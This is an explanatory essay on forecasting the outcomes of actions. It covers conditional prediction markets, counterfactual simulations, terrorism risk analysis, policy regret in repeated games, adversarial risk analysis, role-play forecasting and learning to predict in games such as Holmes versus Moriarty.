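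Dynomight proved that changing the payouts wouldn't solve the problem in markets that refund all bets when the price ends below some threshold. The proof uses the same idea as Chen and colleagues'. If two traders disagree only about what would happen in the cases that lead to a refund, they have the same expected earnings under any payout formula, so their bids can't reveal the disagreement.

Both sides agree that random decisions would work. *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* describes a version in which the organiser cancels all bets 99.9% of the time and is then free to use the prices. The other 0.1% of the time, the bets stand and the organiser picks an action at random. Traders therefore have to forecast the effect of an action whose selection nobody's private reasons can influence. Because the bets so rarely stand, payouts have to be about a thousand times larger to make trading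 worthwhile. The post suggests buying insurance to cover these payouts, but commenters worried about how much money traders would have to tie up in bets that almost never count.

A commenter there raised a more serious problem for strategy. Someone who fears a lawsuit from Apple might want to know what would happen if Apple sued, but can't make Apple decide at random whether to sue. The scheme works only for actions taken by the organiser and others who agree to take part.

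As a cheaper method, Hanson has suggested that organisations reject a random 5% of the changes they would otherwise have adopted. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change, though the estimates for adopted changes could still be biased. The bets on what happens without a change would probably have to apply only to the randomly rejected changes, because otherwise the prices would also reflect proposals that the organisation rejected for a reason.

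Dynomight is right about most conditional markets as people use them, since boards and presidents usually know things that traders don't and rarely decide at random. Hanson is right that an organisation can remove most of the bias if it accepts his conditions. In a rock-paper-scissors match on Manifold, traders' prices determined the moves against a single opponent. The traders won 4–3, but this is weak evidence because a team that moved at random would win such a match half the time.

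People still infer effects from prices. In July 2026, Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* estimated that the candidate Platner was reducing the Democrats' chance of winning an election by about 10 percentage points compared with an unknown replacement. It based this estimate on how the party's odds of winning moved with the odds that Platner would drop out. The post acknowledges that this assumes the news behind these movements didn't also change the Democrats' prospects in some other way. A scandal that made Platner more likely to drop out could easily have done so.

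### Worlds that can run twice

Researchers can use a simulation to check forecasts about actions that nobody took. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, used this approach in its FOCUS (Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings) programme. The programme was due to begin in July 2018, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts draft FOCUS BAA*.

IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* defines counterfactual forecasts as statements about what would have happened if circumstances had been different. Analysts make such claims whenever they draw lessons from a failure. If they conclude that an agency would have avoided a mistake by considering more hypotheses, they are forecasting the result of something the agency didn't do.

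These questions can be harder to answer than questions about an action's average effect. Among 100 troubled firms in the price-cut example, 40 would fail without a cut and 30 with one. These rates would be the same whether the cut saved ten firms and ruined none, or saved 30 and ruined 20 others. If a particular firm cut its prices and then failed, we can't tell from the rates whether it would have survived without the cut.

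Since history can't be rerun, IARPA's FOCUS programme had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. In *The "What If" Continuum*, the contractor Charles River Analytics describes its $4.5 million project with several universities to help analysts reason about alternative paths. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who led the research that identified the superforecasters, entered an IARPA tournament on counterfactual forecasting with some of those forecasters. IARPA says that FOCUS improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its summary of the programme gives no accuracy figures. The programme therefore offers a way to test counterfactual forecasts, but little public evidence of how well people make them.

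*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests AI systems' forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build competing civilisations. The AI system receives a report on the current state of the game and answers questions about its future. The researchers then continue the game and score the answers. For questions about causes, they use pairs of games that differ by an intervention. For example, if a civilisation makes peace in one game and stays at war in the other, they can check a forecast for each.

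In the game Freeciv, every action can be tried, so there is no need for random decisions or enormous payments. But good scores would show only that a forecaster understands cause and effect in the game. To predict the result of a real peace offer, it would also need to know how a real government would respond.

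## What changes when the opponent reacts to your choice?

In the price-cut example, cutting prices reduced a firm's risk of failure as long as rivals didn't cut theirs in response. If rivals do respond, the firm needs to know how they will react to each option it is considering. A long debate over how the US government assesses terrorism risk shows what goes wrong when a forecast leaves out such reactions.

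### The dispute over terrorism risk

After the attacks of September 2001, the US government merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. Congress urged the new department to work with the national laboratories on assessing threats. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, recount that the laboratories proposed probabilistic risk assessment, a method first developed for accidents at nuclear reactors. A common version for terrorism multiplies three numbers:

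risk = probability of an attack × probability that it succeeds if it occurs × consequence if it succeeds

For example, if an anthrax attack has a 10% chance of happening and a 50% chance of succeeding, and would kill 2,000 people if it succeeded, the risk is 100 expected deaths. Officials can rank threats this way and spend money on the largest. Engineers rank valve failures in much the same way, which works because a valve's failure rate doesn't depend on what the engineers conclude about it.

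In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, criticised the Department of Homeland Security's assessment of bioterrorism risk. The department had treated terrorists' decisions as chance events and asked experts to estimate how likely each one was. The committee objected that terrorists can observe American defences and choose their attacks accordingly, and it recommended modelling them as intelligent adversaries.

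Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the method in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, for terrorism as for natural hazards. An analyst can estimate the probability of each attack given the current defences, and reassess it when the defences change.

Reassessment may come too late. Suppose a government can protect one of two ports. An attack kills 1,000 people at an unprotected port and 100 at a protected one, and the attacker always chooses the port with less protection. While port A is protected, a perfect forecaster gives a 100% chance that the next attack will hit port B. The government moves its protection to B, so the attacker hits A and kills 1,000 people. After reassessment the forecast is 100% for A, the government moves its protection back, and the attacker kills 1,000 people at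 B. Each forecast is correct for the defences in place when the forecaster makes it.

If the government could instead split its protection so that an attack on either port killed 200 people, it would do much better. To know this in advance, it needs a forecast for each defence it might choose, including those it has never tried. These are action forecasts, whereas a probability of attack given today's defences is an event forecast. Real terrorists behave somewhat like the attacker in this example. *In the Opponent's Shoes*, by Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller, cites several studies in which terrorists quickly changed targets after security tightened at the original one.

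The forecast itself can also change what the attacker does. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who sees the ranking. He avoids the top two because the government may be ready for them, avoids the bottom two because they may be too hard, and carries out the third. Better experts wouldn't help, because he will carry out whichever attack they put third. Another attacker, who doesn't know which attacks would work, might trust the experts and choose the one they consider most likely to succeed, so even a random ranking would come true.

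### What the attacker can find out

A government could avoid both problems by keeping its assessment secret. Brown and Cox therefore give an example in which the attacker never sees the assessment. He can carry out either plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the death toll to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for both.

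The obvious forecast is that the attacker will choose B, which is twice as likely to work, so the defender should concentrate on B. But suppose the attacker can find out whether B would work before he decides. There is a 60% chance that he learns it would, and then he attacks with B. Otherwise he tries A, which has a 30% chance of success. The two defences save the following numbers of lives on average:

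- Defending only against B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- Defending against both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The defender had the right probability of success for both plans, but she wrongly assumed that the attacker would choose with the same information she had. If his research could only move B's chance of success to 40% or 80%, and A's to 25% or 35%, he would choose B whatever he found, and she would be right to concentrate on B.

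Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can find out whether either plan would work, and who prefers A if both would. The expected deaths in each case follow from their numbers:

| | Attacker learns little | Attacker learns whether B works | Attacker learns whether each works |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defend against B** | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| **Defend against both** | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

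A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out can't tell which column applies. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which here means choosing the defence whose worst-case expected loss is smallest. That is the split defence, with at most 144,000 expected deaths. But if the attacker learns little, twice as many people die under the split defence as under the other one.

The defender can instead forecast what the attacker can learn. If only the first two columns are possible, she should concentrate on B when she thinks the chance that he can research it is below 62.5%, and otherwise split her defences. If a forecaster could supply this probability, it would be a better basis for her decision than the worst case.

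By Brown and Cox's numbers, an attacker's chance of carrying out a successful attack rises from 60% to 72% if he can research both plans, because he no longer wastes effort on a plan that will fail. He stays at home the other 28% of the time, when he learns that neither plan would work. These numbers don't support Brown and Cox's suggestion that better information for attackers may reduce the threat by keeping some of them at home.

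In another of their examples, attackers know something that doesn't appear in the defender's records. Some attacks are the work of elite teams and others of ordinary ones:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| **Elite teams** | 500 of 1,000 succeed (50%) | 10 of 11 succeed (91%) |
| **Ordinary teams** | 5 of 100 succeed (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeed (10%) |
| **All teams** | 505 of 1,100 succeed (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeed (11%) |

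The defender sees only the bottom row, so she strengthens her defences against A. But B is about twice as likely to succeed for either kind of team. If all the teams switched to B and these success rates stayed the same, the share of attacks that succeed would rise from 29% to 49%. This is the same trap as with the firms that cut their prices, but here the defender's own decision pushes the attackers towards the more dangerous option. The example is a little contrived, since attackers who knew these success rates would need a reason, such as cost, to send nearly all their elite teams on attack A.

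Ezell replied that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that other methods would work on real problems. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample refutes a general claim. They added that expert forecasts of what other countries and fighters will do are slightly worse than random guesses. That is hard to accept as a general rule given the superforecasters' later record.

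Ezell and colleagues are right that probability theory doesn't rule out forecasts about terrorists. The formula would give the correct expected loss if analysts estimated its three numbers separately for every defence under consideration, and allowed for what attackers might learn before they attack. But analysts can fill in the formula without doing either, and Brown and Cox show that the result can then be worse than useless. They want analysts to model attackers' decisions explicitly, and to hedge where they can't.

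### Two ways to measure regret

Computer scientists encountered the same problem in online learning, the study of programs that choose repeatedly and learn from the results. They usually judge such a program by its regret, which is how much more it would have scored by repeating the single best move in every round. Regret can be calculated in two ways when the opponent reacts.

*External regret* holds the opponent's moves fixed. It compares the program's earnings with what another move would have earned against the moves that the opponent actually made. *Policy regret* also takes account of how the opponent would have responded to the other move. If u_t is the payoff in round t, which may depend on all the program's moves so far, and a_1, a_2 and so on are the moves it made, the definitions are:

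external regret = max over a of Σ u_t(a_1, …, a_{t−1}, a) − Σ u_t(a_1, …, a_t)

policy regret = max over a of Σ u_t(a, …, a) − Σ u_t(a_1, …, a_t)

The two are equal when the opponent is the weather, which doesn't react to your choice. They can differ greatly in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The difference can arise when the opponent plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move.

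A player who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each of the next 99, for a total of 104. Tit-for-tat cooperated once and defected 99 times. Against those moves, constant cooperation would have earned 3 points, so defecting was the best choice and external regret is zero. But if the player had cooperated throughout, tit-for-tat would have done so too, and the player would have earned 300. Policy regret is therefore 196. If we also allow plans that switch between moves, policy regret is 198, because a player could earn 302 by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last.

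The player who always cooperates has an external regret of 200, because 100 defections against a cooperating opponent would have earned 500. External regret thus ranks the player with 104 points above the player with 300. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) object that a program can achieve low regret of this kind by making the alternatives look bad. Always defecting does this because it provokes the opponent into defecting, and cooperating against a defector scores less than defecting.

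Policy regret is the better measure, but Arora and colleagues proved that no program can keep it low against every opponent. Any learning program has at least one move that it sometimes makes in the first round. An opponent could respond to that move by taking a point from the program in every later round, whatever it does, and take nothing if it starts with any other move. A program that chooses between two opening moves with equal probability will lose 49.5 points on average over 100 rounds, and its policy regret will grow in proportion to the length of the game. Its external regret is zero, because every move is equally good from the second round onwards.

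*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) extends the result to games in which moves also change the situation the players are in. The learner there could have done better only by starting differently. A perfect plan forecaster would avoid this problem by letting the learner compare the opponent's reactions to every plan before the first move. An event forecaster wouldn't help, because it could correctly predict that the learner will lose a point in every remaining round without revealing that a different first move would have prevented those losses.

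Learning becomes possible again if the opponent has a limited memory. In Arora and colleagues' method, the program repeats each move for longer than the opponent can remember and judges it by its average result. Suppose the program faces tit-for-tat. If it changes its move every round, it gets 5 points whenever it defects and 0 whenever it cooperates, so defecting looks better. If it repeats each move for ten rounds, ten defections after cooperating earn 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points, while ten cooperations after defecting earn 0 + 9 × 3 = 27, which shows that cooperating is better.

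This takes time. For a choice among a fixed number of moves, the method guarantees that policy regret grows no faster than about T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds, so the limit on average regret per round falls tenfold when the game becomes a thousand times longer. A company can try thousands of prices on a website this way, but a government can't fight thousands of wars to learn how its enemies respond. Some opponents also have very long memories, like an ally who never again trusts a country that broke a treaty.

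*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) showed that a program can't always do well on both measures. Play against tit-for-tat illustrates why. Each time a player cooperates, it scores 1 or 2 points less than it would have by defecting against the same move, and these losses add up to its external regret. To keep external regret low, the player must therefore hardly ever cooperate, and then tit-for-tat hardly ever cooperates either.

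They found that the conflict disappears if both players use learning programs that have low external regret and are stable, meaning that a few recent moves barely change what they do next. Many common learning programs are stable, but tit-for-tat isn't, because a single move changes its behaviour completely. Low regret between stable programs isn't necessarily a good result, though. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such programs would both end up defecting and earn about 1 point a round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. This still counts as low policy regret in the theorem because only short departures from what a player did are considered, and a short spell of cooperation wouldn't change the other program's behaviour.

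### Forecast the opponent, then choose

A planner could try to forecast the opponent's reasoning too. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, argued that a player should use whatever evidence she has to assign probabilities to the other players' moves, as she would for any other uncertain event, and then choose her best response. Levi (1998), in *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium*, explains that on this view it is an empirical question whether the other players are rational, or think that she is. Rational players can then fail to reach a Nash equilibrium because they may have different expectations of each other.

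The economist John Harsanyi objected to the paper in a comment, *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). He wrote that ignoring game theory's solutions discards the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. Suppose a shop's rival has held a sale in 30% of past Januaries, but a sale this year would lose the rival money whatever the shop does. Someone who looks only at the record would put the chance of a sale at 30%, while someone who knows the rival's costs and trusts it to act on them would put it at 0%.

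Kadane and Larkey can accept the example, since the rival's costs are evidence too. They and Harsanyi disagree about how much a forecaster can predict from rationality alone. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Each outcome is an equilibrium, so to predict which side the other driver will choose, you need to know the local custom as well as that she is rational. Harsanyi's point is strongest when there is no record to learn from, as with a new opponent. It doesn't justify assuming that people are rational when the evidence suggests otherwise, and Harsanyi claimed only that game theory could help form reasonable expectations in such cases.

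A less obvious problem is how to define the probability of an opponent's move. Decision theorists often define a person's probability for an event by the bets she would accept on it. Aumann and Dreze (2005), in *Assessing Strategic Risk*, point out that a bet on an opponent's move can change the game. An airline that would win $10 million if a rival entered its market would have less reason to keep the rival out, and a rival that knew about the bet would be more likely to enter.

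In Aumann and Dreze's example, two players each make a high or low choice. They get 7 points each if both choose high, 1 point each if both choose low and nothing if they differ, so one would expect both to choose high. If each player also has a side bet that pays 8 points when the other chooses low, they get 9 points each for both choosing low and still only 7 for both choosing high. High is then no longer the obvious choice, even though neither player's choice affects her own bet. Aumann and Dreze avoid such bets by using only the player's preferences among her actual strategies and lotteries over the game's outcomes. They prove that if these preferences are consistent, she chooses as if she had probabilities for the opponent's moves and maximised her expected payoff. This supports Kadane and Larkey's approach, but it doesn't provide a way to arrive at good probabilities.

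### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis is meant to fill that gap. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) describe an analyst who advises only one side. She considers the decision from the opponent's point of view, assigns probabilities to everything she doesn't know about him, and works out how likely he is to make each move. She then chooses her client's best response.

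Someone choosing against an opponent faces three kinds of uncertainty: what will happen once both sides have moved, what the opponent wants and believes, and how he makes decisions. Banks and colleagues illustrate them with a sealed-bid auction in which Daphne and Apollo compete for a first edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. The book is worth $175 to Daphne, and she thinks it is worth between $140 and $200 to Apollo, with every amount equally likely. If she expects him to bid its full value to him, her best bid is $157.50. If she expects him to bid 90% of that value, her best bid is $150.50. Her bid changes because she expects him to choose his bid differently, even though her beliefs about what the book is worth to him stay the same.

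Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, apply the method to a choice about air marshals. The Department of Homeland Security has to decide whether to put undercover marshals on all flights, and terrorists have to decide whether to attempt a hijacking without knowing what the department chose. An attempt has a 10% chance of success with marshals on board and an 80% chance without them. The department's payoffs, which include the cost of the marshals, are:

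| | Hijacking succeeds | No successful hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| **Marshals** | 0 | 80 |
| **No marshals** | 10 | 100 |

If the terrorists make an attempt, the department's expected payoff is 72 with marshals and 28 without. If the terrorists don't, it is 80 with marshals and 100 without. The department should therefore use marshals if the chance of an attempt is above about 31%.

To estimate that chance, Rios and Rios Insua assume two classes of attacker. Attackers in the more sophisticated class consider the department's decision before making their own. The analyst doesn't know what such an attacker thinks the department wants or expects, so a computer draws possible values at random, finds the department's best choice given those values, and repeats this 10,000 times. This gives an estimate of how likely the attacker thinks marshals are. The computer then draws the attacker's own payoffs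 and beliefs at random, another 10,000 times, and counts how often an attempt is his best choice.

The chance of an attempt was 84% for the sophisticated class and 39% for the other. The department thinks that 80% of the threat comes from the sophisticated class, so the overall chance of an attempt is 0.8 × 84% + 0.2 × 39% = 75%. Using marshals is then worth 74, and not using them is worth about 46.

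The reasoning could go on forever, because the attacker may think about what the department thinks he thinks. Rios and Rios Insua stop where the department has no more information and treat every value at that point as equally likely. If the recommendation depends on that assumption, the analyst has to gather more information. Here the 75% could be far off without changing the decision. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely reasoned more than two steps ahead, which suggests that stopping early often does little harm.

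One probability of an attempt is enough in this example because the terrorists can't see what the department chose. If they could see it, the department would need a separate probability for each choice. Suppose everybody knows there are marshals on board, and the chance of an attempt is only 5%. That is below 31%, so someone who treated it as fixed would remove the marshals and expect a payoff of 96. But the chance was only 5% because the marshals were deterring attempts. If it is 90% without them, removing them would leave the department with a payoff of 35. Adversarial risk analysis avoids this mistake by estimating the attacker's response to each defence separately.

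Banks and colleagues show that when the defender moves first and the attacker sees her move, their method, adversarial risk analysis, leads to the same choice as Harsanyi's theory of games in which players lack information about each other. The two approaches can differ when both sides move at once. Harsanyi's theory assumes that the players' beliefs about each other are common knowledge, which is hard to believe of a government and a terrorist group that hide their intentions. Adversarial risk analysis drops this assumption, but the analyst has to make many more guesses.

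The usual version of the method also assumes that the attacker maximises his expected payoff. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller conclude from psychological and political research that terrorists are boundedly rational, meaning that they respond to costs and risks but often hold biased beliefs and don't always choose targets that serve their long-term goals. Banks and colleagues allow for this by mixing several models of the opponent. An analyst might think it equally likely that the opponent seeks an equilibrium, doesn't think strategically at all or reasons one step ahead. The analyst also has to judge how to weight the models, and a good record of forecasting public events gives limited guidance on that.

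### Game theorists, students and role-play

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Kesten Green (2002) tested whether knowing game theory helps people forecast decisions in real conflicts. Green disguised six conflicts and asked students and 21 game theory experts to pick the actual decision from a list. Other students role-played the parties, and Green took the decision they reached as their forecast. The students who used their own judgment were right 28% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the role-players 64%.

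The game theorists' advantage came from the one conflict in which the parties didn't interact. In the other five they were right 28% of the time and the students 27%. Some commentators suggested that Green had picked conflicts that didn't suit game theory, so he added three of the kinds that game theorists had themselves chosen to forecast. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, reports the following percentages of correct forecasts for all eight:

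| Conflict | Guessing | Students' judgment | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seeking government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers' dispute over an investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
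| Iraq and Syria's dispute over water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

The game theorists did better on the new conflicts, getting 39% right, but the role-players still got 63%. Before hearing the results, 77 academics, students and professionals typically guessed that game theorists would be right 50% of the time and role-players 40%.

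Role-play beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts, but eight is a small sample. The game theorists were unpaid volunteers who spent less than 40 minutes on most of their forecasts. More effort doesn't seem to help, since the forecasts that took longer were right slightly less often. Experience doesn't seem to help either, since game theorists with less than five years of it were right 38% of the time, and the others 29%. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green and Armstrong (2004) found that other experts who relied on their own judgment were also little better than novices. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) considers the first experiment biased in favour of game theory, if anything, but he is Green's co-author and so isn't an independent judge.

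Green tested how game theorists handle a practical forecasting problem, so we can infer little from the results about a careful model built with good information on the parties' goals. But the results suggest that much of the difficulty is in working out how each side will react to the other's moves. Role-players don't have to do this in their heads, because another person makes the next move and they respond to it.

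A negotiator could role-play several opening offers to get an action forecast for each. Green scored only the decisions that followed from what the real parties did, so his results don't show how accurate forecasts for other actions would be. The negotiator would also have to believe the forecasts. In 1999 the New Zealand company Contact Energy had its executives play the managers of rival firms in a new electricity market. The executives ignored the results, which were far from what they thought sensible. A manager later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost".

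## Can an opponent who is trying to be unpredictable be forecast?

Terrorists and wage negotiators have definite goals that an analyst can study. An opponent whose success depends on surprise is harder to forecast, because if he can guess the forecast, he has a reason to do something else.

### Holmes and Moriarty

In 1928, and again in a 1935 article, the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later wrote *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* with von Neumann, illustrated this with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is fleeing from London to Dover by train, with one stop at Canterbury. His enemy Moriarty has seen him leave and can follow on a faster train. Holmes expects Moriarty to go straight to Dover, so he gets off at Canterbury and escapes. But a cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen this and stopped at Canterbury, in which case Holmes should have stayed on the train, and this reasoning can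 continue without end.

Morgenstern concluded that better foresight only lengthens the chain. In a passage quoted in *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (Glasner, 2017), he wrote that the chain can't be broken "by an act of knowledge", but only by an arbitrary decision, which each man would then have to foresee too. He thought economists who assumed unlimited foresight were therefore contradicting themselves.

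Von Neumann and Morgenstern offered a solution in 1944. They gave Moriarty these payoffs, which Holmes wants to keep as low as possible:

| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| **Moriarty goes to Dover** | 100 | 0 |
| **Moriarty stops at Canterbury** | −50 | 100 |

Suppose Holmes chooses at random, with a 40% chance of Dover and a 60% chance of Canterbury. Moriarty then expects 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40 points from Dover and 0.4 × (−50) + 0.6 × 100 = 40 from Canterbury, so he gains nothing by guessing what Holmes is thinking. If Moriarty chooses Dover with a 60% chance, Holmes has no reason to prefer either stop. Each man can know the other's probabilities without wanting to change his own, so the chain of guesses about each other's reasoning ends.

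Under these strategies, Moriarty catches Holmes 48% of the time. Holmes escapes at Canterbury 36% of the time and reaches the Continent the other 16%. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote in a footnote that Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves London. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, objects that Holmes will end up either alive or dead, and that there is nothing wrong with Conan Doyle's ending, in which Holmes watches from Canterbury as Moriarty's train speeds past. The footnote was probably a joke, but Carter is right that the theory gives only the probability of each outcome.

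This answers Morgenstern only in part. Glasner argues that the mixed strategy solves the game if the two men play it repeatedly, but that a single encounter without randomising has no equilibrium, and so no possibility of correct foresight. The solution depends on whether they can randomise, not on how often they meet. Holmes could draw one of five slips of paper from his hat, two of them marked "Dover", even if he makes the journey only once. But drawing a slip is the kind of arbitrary act that Morgenstern said was needed, and neither man can foresee the result.

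### What a forecast of a mixed strategy is worth

Suppose Moriarty can forecast Holmes's probabilities perfectly. Both stops are worth an average of 40 points to him, so the forecast doesn't help him choose between them. He could also secure that average without the forecast, by using his own 60/40 mix, so the forecast is worth nothing to him. If he could foresee which slip Holmes will draw, he would get 100 points every time, a gain of 60.

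In matching pennies, knowing that Odd showed heads 70% of the time was worth 0.4 points per round to Even. For any probability p of heads, the value is |2p − 1|, which falls to 0.1 points when p is 55% and to zero when p is 50%. A forecaster who knows that an opponent plays 50/50 gets the same Brier score as someone who always answers 50% out of ignorance.

The forecast of 40 points for either stop holds only as long as Holmes can't predict Moriarty's choice, so Moriarty can't choose however he likes. If he always goes to Dover and Holmes comes to expect it, Holmes will get off at Canterbury and Moriarty will get 0. If he always stops at Canterbury and Holmes comes to expect that, Holmes will go on to Dover and Moriarty will get −50.

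In their 2020 paper on the poker program ReBeL, Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues point out that an action's value in a game with hidden information can depend on how often the player chooses it. Their example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double whenever somebody plays scissors. The best strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who plays this way, all three moves are worth zero on average, so these percentages can't be worked out from the values of the moves. But if a player always chose rock, the opponent would soon switch to paper and win a point per round, and a player who always chose scissors would lose two. The value of a bluff in poker also depends on how often the player bluffs.

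ReBeL therefore evaluates whole situations, including how likely each player is to hold each hand given how both have played. A planner using a forecaster would similarly need a plan forecast, meaning a forecast for a complete strategy, such as playing 40/40/20 against someone who knows the planner is doing so.

### Players who never learn to predict each other

Holmes can work out his 40% only because he knows what each outcome is worth to Moriarty. In general, one player's equilibrium probabilities are those that leave the other indifferent, so they depend on the other's payoffs. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) asked what happens when players don't know each other's payoffs and can learn only by playing.

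In their example, A and B play matching pennies once a day for treats. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If A shows heads and B tails, A buys B a coke. If A shows tails and B heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Their tastes never change, but neither knows how much the other likes each treat.

Suppose B has been alternating between heads and tails, and A predicts that tails is next. A will then certainly show tails, and if B is good at predicting A, she will foresee this and show heads. As with Holmes and Moriarty, they can both predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random.

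However, a rational player chooses at random only when both options are worth the same to her. Suppose B thinks there is a 60% chance that A will show heads. She loses 1 point if she has to buy A a treat, and a coke is worth 1 point to her. If chips are worth c points, heads gives her 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4c on average and tails gives her 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. These are equal only if c = 2. If chips are worth 2.01 points to her, she should always show heads.

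B's tastes could have been anything within some range, so the chance that chips are worth exactly 2 points to her is zero. A different prediction on another day would require a different exact value. But only finitely many sequences of moves can have occurred by any given day, so she could have reached only finitely many predictions by then, and the chance that her tastes fit any of them is still zero. The same is true for A. Neither ever has a reason to randomise, so at least one of them predicts badly every day.

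This argument, which Foster and Young credit to Jordan, assumes that A and B care only about today's treat. Players who think ahead might settle into a predictable pattern of threats and rewards without randomising. Foster and Young proved that thinking ahead doesn't solve the problem. If both players learned to predict, there would be long stretches in which both forecasts were almost right. One player's gain is nearly the other's loss, so both would expect to roughly break even. But if either player strongly favoured one side of the coin, the other would predict this and expect a profit. Both must therefore randomise throughout the stretch, which again requires an exact coincidence in their payoffs.

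The theorem applies to two-player games in which one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss and equilibrium requires both to randomise among all their moves. Each payoff is shifted by a small random amount, drawn once before play begins and known only to the player who receives that payoff. If both players are perfectly rational and learn only from the moves they see, then with probability one at least one of them never learns to predict the other, whatever learning method they use. Learning to predict requires only that the average squared gap between a player's forecasts and the opponent's actual probabilities shrinks to zero, so occasional mistakes are allowed.

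The theorem depends on perfect rationality, so it doesn't cover someone who tosses a coin whenever two options are almost equally good, though she would lose very little by doing so. It also doesn't rule out forecasts by an outsider. If A and B care only about today, they never randomise, so an observer who knew their tastes and how they learn could predict every move. Even an observer without this knowledge might find that their long-run frequencies settle close to equilibrium. Foster and Young mention that this happens in matching pennies under a simple learning rule, where each player assumes that the other's past frequencies will continue and plays the best response.

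### A grain of truth

An earlier theorem seems to contradict this one. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved that players learn to predict each other, and end up playing approximately a Nash equilibrium, if they update their beliefs by the rules of probability and those beliefs start with a "grain of truth". This means that each player gives the opponent's actual strategy some chance, however small.

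For example, suppose Odd always shows heads. Even initially thinks there is a 1% chance of this and a 99% chance that Odd is tossing a fair coin. After seven heads in a row, Even's probability for "always heads" is 56%, and after 14 it is above 99%. But if Even had started at 0%, the probability would have stayed there however many heads Odd showed.

It is hard to ensure that the grain of truth is there. Foster and Young describe two players who each believe that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability, and who consider every value from 0 to 1 possible. Whatever probability a player estimates, one side of the coin will almost always look slightly better to her, and she will choose it for certain. As a result, neither player randomises as the other expects.

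Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that this problem is general: in many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse in a certain sense, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players only need to be able to learn each other's best play, not everything that either might do. He shows that this is possible in an important class of games that includes coordination games, where players want to do the same thing, like the two drivers choosing a side of the road, but this result is less helpful against an opponent who wants to be unpredictable.

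*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a very large set of strategies that avoids the problem. The set contains everything an ordinary computer program could do, as well as the best responses of players who believe that their opponents use strategies from the set. If two such players know the rules of matching pennies and care little about the future, they end up showing heads and tails with nearly equal probability, although nothing in their design requires them to randomise.

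Nachbar's proof doesn't apply because it assumes that every random strategy has a non-random counterpart, and that the random strategy always has at least some minimum probability of making the counterpart's move. The set that Wyeth and colleagues constructed includes a strategy with no such counterpart. This strategy goes through a list of all programs and, in each round, does the opposite of what the next program on the list would do. Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply either, because it needs payoffs that can take any value in a continuous range, which this set-up excludes.

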